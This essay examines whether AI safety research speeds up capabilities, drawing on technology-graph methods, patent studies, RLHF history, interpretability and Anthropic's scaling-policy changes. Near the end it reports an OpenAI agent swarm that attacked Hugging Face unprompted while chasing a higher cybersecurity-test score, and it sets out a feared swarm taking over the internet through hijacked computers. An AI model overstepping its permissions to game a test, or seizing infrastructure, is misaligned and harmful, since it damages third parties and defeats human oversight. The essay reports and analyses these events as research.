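Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed a method in 2019 that would produce arrows. They adapted scenario network mapping, a planning technique in which an arrow means that one thing helps to cause another. Their graph has one layer of nodes for technologies and another for milestones. Ideally, 15 to 20 experts would build it in four half-day sessions:

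1. They identify the technologies behind present-day AI, vote on the most important recent milestones, and write down what led to each one and what might follow from it.
2. One group works forward from today's technologies while another works backward from different visions of AGI.
3. They connect the results on a wall with coloured ribbon, vote on what matters most and look for gaps.
4. They settle the remaining links and add future milestones.

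The experts can also split any node into smaller ones, which is useful because a node such as "language model" contains many separate results.

The paper shows only a generic example of the finished map, so it makes no predictions that can be checked against later events. The authors had tried the method on early-career researchers, but only to develop the procedure. Participants vote to remove unpopular items, which could be a problem for anyone planning strategy, because an unfashionable route may be the one that works.

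Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, want to use a graph to warn governments and the public before AI has some large effect on society. They call the warning signs canaries, after the birds that coal miners used to detect bad air. Experts first suggest milestones, preferably by answering questions about their own work. Machine-learning researchers might describe the limits of the methods they use, and psychologists might describe human abilities that machines lack. The experts then work together to draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows more progress on B, and it can also mean that A is necessary for B.

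A canary is either a hub, which leads to many other milestones, or a bottleneck, which lies on every route to an important one. A safety-focused actor should treat the two differently, because delaying a bottleneck delays everything that depends on it, while delaying a hub may achieve little if there are other ways to reach the milestones it leads to. A hub is also likely to be dual-use in Steiner's sense. A public map of hubs or bottlenecks would help regulators, but it would also show hasty players where to work.

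Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate the method with two examples: voter manipulation and high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They suggested the milestones themselves rather than convening a panel of experts. They warn that drawing such a graph may be as complicated as a full research project, but argue that researchers already use rough mental maps to choose what to work on, so it's better to make these explicit.

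One of their hypothetical examples is already out of date. They imagine that progress in sentiment analysis (judging the feelings expressed in a text) might be an early sign of more engaging bots for manipulating voters, so regulators could monitor that branch of research. But general-purpose language models learned to judge sentiment along with many other things, including how to write the bots' messages, so someone who watched only sentiment analysis would have missed the relevant progress.

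Another model of the paths to high-level machine intelligence maps disagreements about when it will arrive. The nodes include questions on which forecasters differ, and the arrows show how the answers affect the forecast. The model covers several routes, including deep learning with ordinary improvements, hybrids of statistical and symbolic AI, and the emulation of a whole human brain. Emulation depends on good enough brain scanning, but the routes are alternatives, so high-level machine intelligence doesn't require brain scanning, and deep learning has advanced without it. A graph like this helps forecasters find out why they disagree, but it can't replace Steiner's board, because its arrows show what affects a forecast rather than which technologies unlock others.

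None of these projects produced a graph with tested arrows, let alone unlocking rates. Steiner listed uncertainty about the graph as a complication of his game, and it may be the main difficulty in using the game in practice.

### Do prerequisites speed up discovery?

Patents provide a way to test the arrows, because each patent cites earlier patents that it builds on. *Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) used 1.8 million US patents to find out whether progress in one field predicts later progress in the fields that draw on it. The nodes are whole fields of technology, divided into either 36 broad fields, such as "Organic Compounds", or several hundred narrow ones. The arrows are citations. If patents in field j often cite patents in field k, knowledge flows from k to j, and k is upstream of j.

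They measured the arrows using citations from 1975 to 1994 and then predicted how many patents each field would produce in each year from 1995 to 2004. The prediction for field j in year t is

Σ (rate at which j cites k's patents after a years) × (number of patents in k in year t − a)

where the sum covers every other field k and every delay a from one to ten years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that field k produced 1,000 patents in 1990, and that each of its patents typically receives 0.02 citations from field j seven years later. This adds 20 to the prediction for field j in 1997. The main version leaves out citations within a field, although they are the majority, because a field may grow for years for reasons that have nothing to do with its earlier patents.

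The predictions explain about 55% of the differences in patenting between fields and years. Much of that could reflect big fields staying big, so Acemoglu and colleagues also looked at whether a field patents more than usual when the network predicts it will. Here the predictions explain 14% of the variation.

| What they compared | Size of fields | Increase in patents when the prediction is 10% higher |
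|---|---|---|
| Yearly patents, with no adjustments | Broad | 8% |
| Yearly patents, adjusted for each field's usual size and for trends common to all fields | Broad | About 8.5% |
| The same | Narrow | 3–4% |
| Ten-year totals, adjusted for the previous decade's patents | Narrow | 3.5% |

For example, chemical coatings had a similar patenting rate to nuclear and X-ray technology in 1975–1984. Nuclear and X-ray technology drew about a quarter of its outside knowledge from electrical measuring and testing, and coatings depended to a similar degree on a group of miscellaneous chemical technologies. Over the next decade, the chemical group grew much faster than electrical measuring and testing. After 1995, coatings grew twice as fast as nuclear and X-ray technology.

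The links between fields are also stable over time. Their strengths in one decade correlate at more than 0.9 with those in the next, and at more than 0.8 with those in the decade after that. A map of fields therefore stays useful for planning for years, but a map of individual AI results may not last as long.

Related fields may grow together because something affects both, such as higher demand for electronics. Acemoglu and colleagues tested this by reversing the arrows. If shared demand explained the pattern, growth in downstream fields should predict upstream growth about as well as upstream growth predicts downstream growth, but they found that upstream fields play the central role. The results hold when any single broad field is removed, though they depend on keeping at least some computing and communications fields.

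### Inventions that came out of the blue

A sudden, unexpected invention is a better test, because its timing is less likely to depend on events in neighbouring fields. *Why Britain?* (Hallmann, Hanlon and Rosenberger, 2022) studies 65 such "macroinventions" from the Industrial Revolution. Patents from that period contain no systematic citations, so the paper draws arrows by following inventors. If inventors who patented in one field often went on to patent in another, the second field is counted as downstream of the first. On modern US patents, this method gives a network very similar to the one based on citations.

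The draft then compares patenting in the ten years before and after each macroinvention. Patenting rose in fields downstream of the invention but not in fields upstream of it. We would expect this pattern if prerequisites speed up discovery, and a general boom in related industries wouldn't easily explain it. The draft is preliminary, and it assumes nobody could have predicted when the macroinventions would arrive.

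Together, the patent studies provide good evidence for soft prerequisites but much less evidence about hard ones. A citation doesn't show whether the later inventor could have succeeded without the earlier patent, or whether a different patent would have worked as well.

The studies also allow a rough estimate of how much safety work might accidentally speed up capabilities research. Steiner guessed that about ten people do the robustness work that matters for superintelligence, so one more would add roughly 10%. If the 3.5% figure carried over and capabilities research drew only on robustness work, capabilities research would go 3.5% faster. If robustness work supplied a fifth of what it drew on, the speedup would be 0.7%. Extrapolating from patents to AI research is very rough, but the result supports Steiner's view that the effect is small, though not negligible.

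A field's position in the network also matters. Acemoglu and colleagues found that a field benefits mainly from the ten or so narrow fields most important to it. Many high-profile fields, such as drugs, are at the edge of the network, while electrical devices and materials processing are closer to the centre. So other technologies don't necessarily depend much on a famous or profitable one. A safety researcher deciding whether to publish should worry more about how many nearby projects could use the result than about how much attention it will get.

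### Trees, trusses and blocked paths

A dangerous technology is easier to block if the graph is like a tree, with one route to each node, than if it is like a truss, with many. *Innovation-exnovation dynamics on trees and trusses* (Lee and Ortega-Díaz, 2025) models several parallel lines of technology. Each node always leads to the next node in its own line, and leads to the next node in each other line with probability γ. The graph is a tree when γ = 0 and becomes a truss when γ = 1, so that any technology can follow from any in the previous generation.

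Firms move along the arrows and push forward a front of new discoveries. Behind them, another front removes obsolete technologies along with the firms that still depend on them. Cross-links speed up both fronts, because an advance in one line carries others forward. They also spread firms more thinly over the newest technologies, so obsolescence can catch up with discovery and make the system collapse. Collapse here means that innovation disappears, not that AI causes a disaster. Lee and Ortega-Díaz find that a population of firms thrives only under fairly narrow conditions, with few lines and weak links between them.

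They don't discuss blocking, but its effect is easy to calculate from their graph. Suppose there are 12 lines and somebody prevents the discovery directly before a dangerous node in its own line. The node remains reachable if at least one cross-link leads to it. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − γ)¹¹, assuming that people make the discoveries in the other lines.

| Probability of each cross-link (γ) | Average number of arrows into a node | Chance that the node is still reachable |
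|---|---|---|
| 0 (tree) | 1 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 96% |
| 1 (truss) | 12 | 100% |

Even a few cross-links make it hard to block a node by stopping one discovery. In a full truss, blocking a node would require stopping all 12 discoveries in an earlier generation. The same redundancy helps safety-focused actors, because yellow nodes can also be reached by several routes. If one safety method fails, another may still succeed.

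The calculation treats the arrows as alternatives, as Lee and Ortega-Díaz do. If every arrow were a hard prerequisite instead, a densely connected graph would be the easiest kind to block.

Real technology probably lies between a tree and a truss. The patent network is much sparser than a full truss, since a narrow field's 20 most important sources account for about 80% of its citations. The 2009 scenarios did not turn out to be prerequisites, which shows that AI has had alternative broad approaches. Within deep learning, however, everyone who trains the largest models needs an enormous number of fast chips, so computing power may be easier to restrict than any particular idea.

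### Ideas and computing power

Most maps of progress toward advanced AI leave out computing power. The 2009 roadmap charts abilities, and Cremer and Whittlestone's example canaries are new algorithms, solutions to known technical problems and useful applications. The model of forecasters' disagreements is an exception. It compares the hardware each route would need with the hardware likely to be available, and it includes the question of whether better hardware is also the main cause of better algorithms. If it is, the graph needs arrows from computing power to the algorithm nodes as well as to the finished systems.

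The history of deep learning offers some evidence that progress depends on a few key ideas and some that it depends on hardware. Cremer and Whittlestone argue that networks with many layers, and the standard method of training them by small corrections, laid the foundation for unexpectedly fast progress in recognising images, translating text and understanding speech, which suggests that a few ideas were key. But researchers had been training layered networks since the 1980s, and the breakthrough in image recognition came only in 2012, when a team used graphics chips to train a network called AlexNet on more than a million labelled pictures. And in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 far outperformed GPT-2 with nearly the same design but over 100 times as many parameters.

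These episodes show that new ideas and larger computers both mattered, but not how much of the progress each accounts for. There may be no single answer, because some ideas are worth more on larger computers. The transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, suits chips that do many calculations at once. In an invented example, a new design makes a system twice as good on a small computer and five times as good on a large one, and the large computer makes the old design four times as good. Together they make the system 20 times as good. If the design comes first, it seems to contribute a factor of 2 and the computer a factor of 10, but if the computer comes first, the design seems to contribute a factor of 5 and the computer a factor of 4.

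Big and small ideas are hard to separate for a similar reason. The macroinventions of the Industrial Revolution led to more patents in downstream fields, so some of the credit for many small improvements belongs to the large invention that made them possible. Acemoglu and colleagues say their results are mostly about incremental innovation and leave open whether large leaps spread in the same way.

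The answer affects what a safety-focused actor should do. If a few ideas drive progress, withholding one of them could delay red noticeably, until someone else finds it. If progress comes from hundreds of small improvements, withholding any one makes little difference. If it comes mainly from computing power, secrecy about algorithms matters less than who has the chips.

A chip shortage that slows everyone equally doesn't change the odds. But suppose the shortage halves only the world's speed from the shared technique A to red in the four-node game. If the weak actor starts with safety method B and then waits for A, its chance of reaching yellow first rises from 15.6% to 30%. Limiting chips has this effect only if the dangerous work depends on large computers more than the safety work does. That may be true when the safety work is theory or experiments on small models, but it's less likely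 when safety research has to study the most capable systems directly.

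## Did safety research open dangerous paths? RLHF and interpretability

Patent studies estimate how much a prerequisite helps on average across many fields, but a safety researcher has to judge a single result, usually before anyone has built on it. Two lines of alignment research now have enough history to check such judgements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) went from a laboratory demonstration to a commercial chatbot in about five years. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has had a less obvious influence on products, but its findings have contributed to at least one paper on building better language models.

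### From backflips to chatbots

Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn a reward, but it's hard to write down a reward for scrambling an egg, and a system may earn a badly chosen one without doing what people want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind let people choose instead. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the system then trained to earn as much predicted reward as it could. If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

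e^R₁/(e^R₁ + e^R₂)

so a clip that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Christiano wanted to move on to language models immediately, but a prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. His colleague Geoffrey Irving built a larger team in 2018, which published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). A later OpenAI team turned the method into a product, InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by contractors, then trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of answers, and finally used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on the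 reward model. Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same methods, with slightly different data collection, for ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Christiano's defence

Two months later, Christiano defended his part in this in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with AI assistance, and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people may misjudge an action's consequences and an AI might behave well until it can do irreversible damage. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to had no interest in these deeper problems because they thought learning from expensive human judgements was impractical. He worked on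 RLHF to get that boring objection out of the way.

He lists several benefits. Building RLHF lets researchers study how it fails instead of guessing. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same components. And a community that avoids everything commercially useful may never learn how to make its ideas work in practice.

Christiano argues that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He thinks other people would certainly have developed it as it became more important. He also doubts that slowing progress by delaying RLHF does much good. If AI systems look less capable than they are, people underestimate them for longer and then rush to invest when they find out. He also expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have nearly dangerous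 systems to study, so he considers a week gained in 2018 worth little.

Some critics complain that RLHF hides problems by training away their symptoms. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without it, and that companies would otherwise have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes. He doesn't claim that all work on RLHF is good, and wants researchers to show which important failure each project addresses.

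### The ten-billion-dollar objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano at first called this unreasonable, but their views turned out to be closer than they had thought, because Habryka was counting $200–500 billion a year as AI investment.

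| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment because of ChatGPT | About $10 billion | Probably agrees, on Habryka's broad definition |
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT's impact | At least half | Modest, since training on good sample dialogues would have had a very similar effect |

The gap in the second row is largely because Habryka thinks this money goes more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does. He also gives some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT made the race much worse, and was more worried about the number of new competitors than about the weeks.

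Habryka's figures imply that RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks. In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". These two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. All these numbers are guesses, and no one has the data to determine whether Habryka's or Christiano's are closer to the truth.

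Two comparisons come close to testing the third row. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 learned by imitating highly rated answers, while text-davinci-003 used reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. One commenter, however, found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better from its release. Others noted that OpenAI may have changed more than the last stage of training.

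The second is Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which called itself Sydney and became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka thought it had probably been trained without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. That conclusion relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. Another commenter replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF didn't, which suggested poor training in general. A third commenter offered the plausible compromise that RLHF improves good answers only a little but prevents many of the bad ones, which companies care about most when deciding what to release.

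### Who else would have done it?

The strongest evidence for Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF is in the research papers. The 2017 paper cites ten earlier studies, from 2011 to 2016, of reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and says it follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues. Its main contribution was to make the approach work with large neural networks. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes another group that was learning rewards from people's preferences in 2017. Ouyang and colleagues cite work from 2016 to 2020 that used human feedback as a reward in tasks including dialogue, translation and story generation.

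RLHF had many soft prerequisites in place and several groups were close to developing it, so the idea was very unlikely to stay undiscovered. That doesn't show that anyone else would have had a polished version ready for a chatbot in 2022. Habryka pointed out that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF pipeline by then was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent example, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing a commercial bottleneck.

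How much RLHF research sped up AI depends on when RLHF became commercially useful, which was years after its invention. Suppose, for illustration, that without OpenAI's work other companies would have had a usable version in the summer of 2023. ChatGPT would then have come out at most about eight months later than it did, even though the research started in 2017. The delay would have been shorter if a chatbot trained on sample dialogues had impressed the public, or if GPT-4 had done so in March 2023, as Christiano expects. The delay to AGI would have been smaller than the delay to ChatGPT, because chip-makers and researchers would have kept working in the meantime.

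### The models that RLHF needed

A different and possibly more serious criticism is that RLHF gave safety researchers a reason to want better language models, because it works only on models good enough for human feedback to be worth giving. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* makes this case using excerpts from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. According to Hao, Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, found GPT-1 too limited for a meaningful conversation about human values. He worked with Alec Radford, who had developed GPT-1, and safety researchers helped train the larger models that led to GPT-2. In a conversation between Anthropic's co-founders that the company published, one of them called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up".

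The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and says that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. The critic also says the post is not a balanced analysis, and some of the material in it weakens the claim. Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling and was keen to test his own ideas about it, while other leaders wanted publicity or a big success. OpenAI might have built GPT-3 without any safety motive, though perhaps later.

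Christiano partly agrees with this criticism. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that the big argument for a negative impact concerns safety-minded people helping to train language models, not RLHF itself. In a technology graph, this harm comes from a prerequisite of RLHF, whereas the usual advice is to look at what a node leads to. A safety-focused actor planning a project should therefore also ask which prerequisites it will have to develop and who else would want them.

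### Inherent and instrumental dual use

In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Steiner distinguishes inherent from instrumental dual use. Dual use is inherent when customers want the alignment method itself, as with RLHF. It is instrumental when other people want only a sub-goal of an alignment plan, such as robustness. Larger language models were such a sub-goal for researchers who wanted to try RLHF on them.

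RLHF shows a weakness in the argument, which Steiner mostly accepts, that inherent dual use is fairly harmless. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of particular people, mainly their contractors and themselves, rather than human values in general. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers and their hired labellers picked the same answer out of four only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with 25% by chance. The paper also warns that training gives the model an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

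A chatbot that pleases the labellers can satisfy customers, but a superintelligence needs something better. Jan Leike, a co-author of both the 2017 and the 2022 papers, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he fundamentally didn't think RLHF would scale to much more capable systems. If he is right, RLHF unlocked green nodes immediately but left most of the path to yellow unfinished.

### Hungry Hungry Hippos

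Interpretability is dual-use mainly as a means to other ends. People need to understand how an AI works both to check it for hidden goals and to improve it.

The best-known example comes from *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a possible replacement for attention. Attention is the part of a transformer that compares each word with the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, so long texts take a lot of computation. State space models instead carry a running summary forward, which takes less computation on long texts, but they had been worse at language.

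To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested state space models on small artificial tasks. One was based on induction heads, which interpretability researchers at Anthropic had described earlier that year. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it, so after one mention of "Mrs Dalloway" it predicts "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears. Existing state space models did badly on this task, so Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to fix the weakness. It came within 0.4 points of a transformer on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A small hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0 points.

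A discovery about how transformers work thus gave engineers a target for designing a different kind of model. But the other main task in the paper, associative recall, tests a similar ability, and researchers had used it for years before anyone described induction heads. Fu and colleagues might well have found the same weakness with that task alone. The episode is therefore good evidence of an arrow from interpretability to capabilities, but it gives little reason to think the arrow is strong.

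Alignment researchers still disagree about how much interpretability has advanced capabilities. Some think it has never led to a major advance that wouldn't have happened anyway. Others suspect that it has changed the way many engineers think about neural networks, much as a good textbook would, in ways that citations don't show. Interpretability work also teaches skills that researchers can take to better-paid capabilities jobs. A technology graph leaves this out because it doesn't track researchers who change fields.

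### Whether to publish

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that there was no general answer. They recommended showing work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. Steiner called the discussion excellent and singled out the opinion of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher.

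In his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, Stephen Casper argued that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help engineers with practical problems. Steiner reads part of the series as advice to look for good side effects. But a tool useful enough to meet Casper's standard will probably also help people who build more capable models. Work that finds a fault without helping anyone fix it would be safer to publish but would do less for alignment.

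### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

If researchers could measure safety and capability separately, they could at least check which one a new method improves. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested how separate the usual measurements are. Ren and colleagues gave each of many language models a single capability score based on standard tests, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Several popular benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, correlated closely, while others, such as tests for sycophancy, did not. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, the more capable models scored as less safe.

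If a safety benchmark had a correlation of 0.8 with general capability (an invented figure), capability would account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in its scores. A laboratory could then report steady progress on safety just by training larger models. The correlation wouldn't make research on that benchmark harmful, but doing the research would be like working on a node in the tech-tree game that other players are about to unlock anyway.

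Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT models of the same size and architecture. In tasks where the answer should contain only information from the user's text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On a truthfulness test, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but did no better on two tests of bias. RLHF made it worse at some standard language tasks until the researchers mixed in some of the original training.

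Model size can't explain these differences, so a safety measure can improve without a larger model. But they are still differences between chatbots. The method that made InstructGPT more truthful also made it easier to sell, and we can't tell from either result whether the method brought yellow nearer than red.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Steiner suggests asking whether other people would also like to use a result. For RLHF the answer was already clearly yes in 2017, because Christiano and colleagues advertised that their method made human oversight practical for the most advanced reinforcement-learning systems. The strength and timing of the arrows were much harder to foresee. Habryka, who said he might be misremembering, recalled Christiano arguing before ChatGPT that a lack of RLHF was probably not holding back commercial AI, because otherwise more companies would have been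 working on it.

Christiano also misjudged the benefits. He had expected follow-up methods such as debate to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He was therefore fairly persuaded by the criticism that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited small models. That criticism is more about wasted effort than danger, and he could hardly have foreseen the problem in 2017.

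Nobody can rerun the years after 2017 without RLHF, so we can't tell from the history how much it sped up progress. Even an exact figure wouldn't settle RLHF's colour in the graph, because a few weeks' acceleration could be worth it if RLHF makes later alignment methods possible, but not if it mainly helps companies sell systems that nobody can control. Forecasts would be more informative than arguments made afterwards. Habryka offered to bet that Sydney's failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's if Microsoft tried to fix them with more supervised training and no RLHF. Before publishing, a researcher could write down a similar prediction of who will use the result, for what, and how soon they would have found it themselves.

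## Anthropic as a test of strategy at the frontier

People have much the same argument about Anthropic as they do about RLHF. Its founders wanted to make AI safer, and the company now builds some of the most capable models in the world. In the tech-tree game, Anthropic would be a safety-focused player that decided to become a strong one.

### Why a cautious company would want to be ahead

Anthropic's original reason for working at the frontier was access to strong models. According to *Core views on AI safety* (2023), many of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how their methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models. *The Checklist*, a plan for the company's safety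 work, therefore treats a shortage of computing power or a botched training run as a threat to that work.

In the four-node game, a weak actor did best by working on safety method B before anyone had the shared technique A. If Anthropic is right that B often requires A, that strategy is often unavailable. But a safety-focused group wouldn't necessarily have to build A itself, since it could wait for someone else to build it and then ask for access. Anthropic answers that the research needs an institution that can work with large models, puts safety first, and can quickly apply new safety methods to real systems.

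Anthropic also hopes to influence its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". The company publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its reputation for good practices attracts staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He denies that "Race to the Top" means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

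Good practices could also become law. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, published by Anthropic, notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and argues that a legal duty to publish them would stop companies from withdrawing them later. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require developers to publish such frameworks. The practices have clearly spread, but it's less clear that this happened because Anthropic was at the frontier, since the account of how they spread is Anthropic's own.

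Finally, a company that is ahead can stop for a while and still be ahead, which is how a lead allows more safety in the 2013 race model.

The strength of these reasons depends on how hard alignment is, and Anthropic describes three possibilities. If it's easy, existing methods such as RLHF are nearly enough and little depends on what Anthropic does. If it's hard but solvable, access to strong models is most valuable. If it's practically impossible, Anthropic's job would be to prove this and raise the alarm. Anthropic admits that the worst case may look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. Building stronger models to find out how hard alignment is is a poor plan if we learn the answer only when the models become dangerous.

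### The case against another strong competitor

Anthropic worried from the start about speeding up the field. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research. It began releasing Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In 2023 Anthropic said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress.

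Claude 3 put this caution in doubt in March 2024, when Anthropic reported that it beat GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. In the debate over whether the release was net negative, Riggs thought it unlikely to make OpenAI hurry. That may be right about one release, but a permanent third competitor affects how much of a lead anyone can expect to have. In the 2013 model, more teams usually mean a closer runner-up, and in Gan's model, three labs race harder than two.

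The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top, and that this encourages its competitors to run in both races. thezvi considers this a bad trade because the safety standards at the "top" are still far too low. Amodei partly concedes the objection, writing that the strategy works better for the leading company but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind, which thezvi takes as a reason not to lead.

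Amodei argues in defence that many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so what matters is how they do it. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

The disagreement is largely about where Anthropic's staff, money and chips would have gone without it, which neither side can observe. If a less careful company would have taken its place, Anthropic makes the race safer without making it more crowded. If those resources would have gone to OpenAI or Google, the field without Anthropic might move about as fast but have fewer competitors and a larger lead at the top. If some of the researchers would have stayed out of frontier development, the critics' case is even stronger.

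### From a promise to a condition

A company that plans to use its lead to be more cautious needs a way to hold itself to that plan. Anthropic's was the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other companies did.

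Version 3.0 replaced this in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now makes the company's commitments to delay depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
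| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

As an example of the first row, suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and treats any lead under two months as insignificant. (The policy doesn't define "significant", so these numbers are invented.) Anthropic would then have about four months for extra precautions. If a competitor catches up faster than expected, the commitment ends sooner, even if the safety work is unfinished.

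No row of the table covers a close race against a less careful competitor, which is the most dangerous situation in the 2013 model. Anthropic has since addressed this gap, but without requiring a pause. Anthropic (2026) explains that version 3.1, from April, made it clearer that the company may pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.4, from July, adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table leaves out.

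Anthropic defends the change by arguing that one developer's pause may leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* mentions a second argument, that the old policy discouraged honesty because declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold would have triggered expensive precautions or even a pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, adds that the company had always been free to revise the policy, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression.

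These are serious arguments, and the first is what one would expect from a model in which the fastest developer determines the risk. But they count against the original case for being at the frontier. If a lead is useful because it lets the company be more cautious, a policy that requires caution only when there is clear evidence of a lead will often not require any.

Anthropic appears to have given up some of its lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports Amodei saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The size of the lead is Amodei's own estimate. Still, no team did the same in 43 games of Intelligence Rising. Holding back a product has limits, though, because a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research.

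### Asking everyone to slow down

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had told them to attack it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training because of the breach, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development". Anthropic, which had had similar but less severe incidents, also paused some training that summer.

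In the same month, employees of several frontier companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they called for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI replied that acceleration might at some point become so high that the world would need to pace it (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

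By September Amodei thought that point had come. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also argued that a pause in 2023 would have been of little use because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about alignment, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

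1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access like that of an employee, so that others can check what it does.
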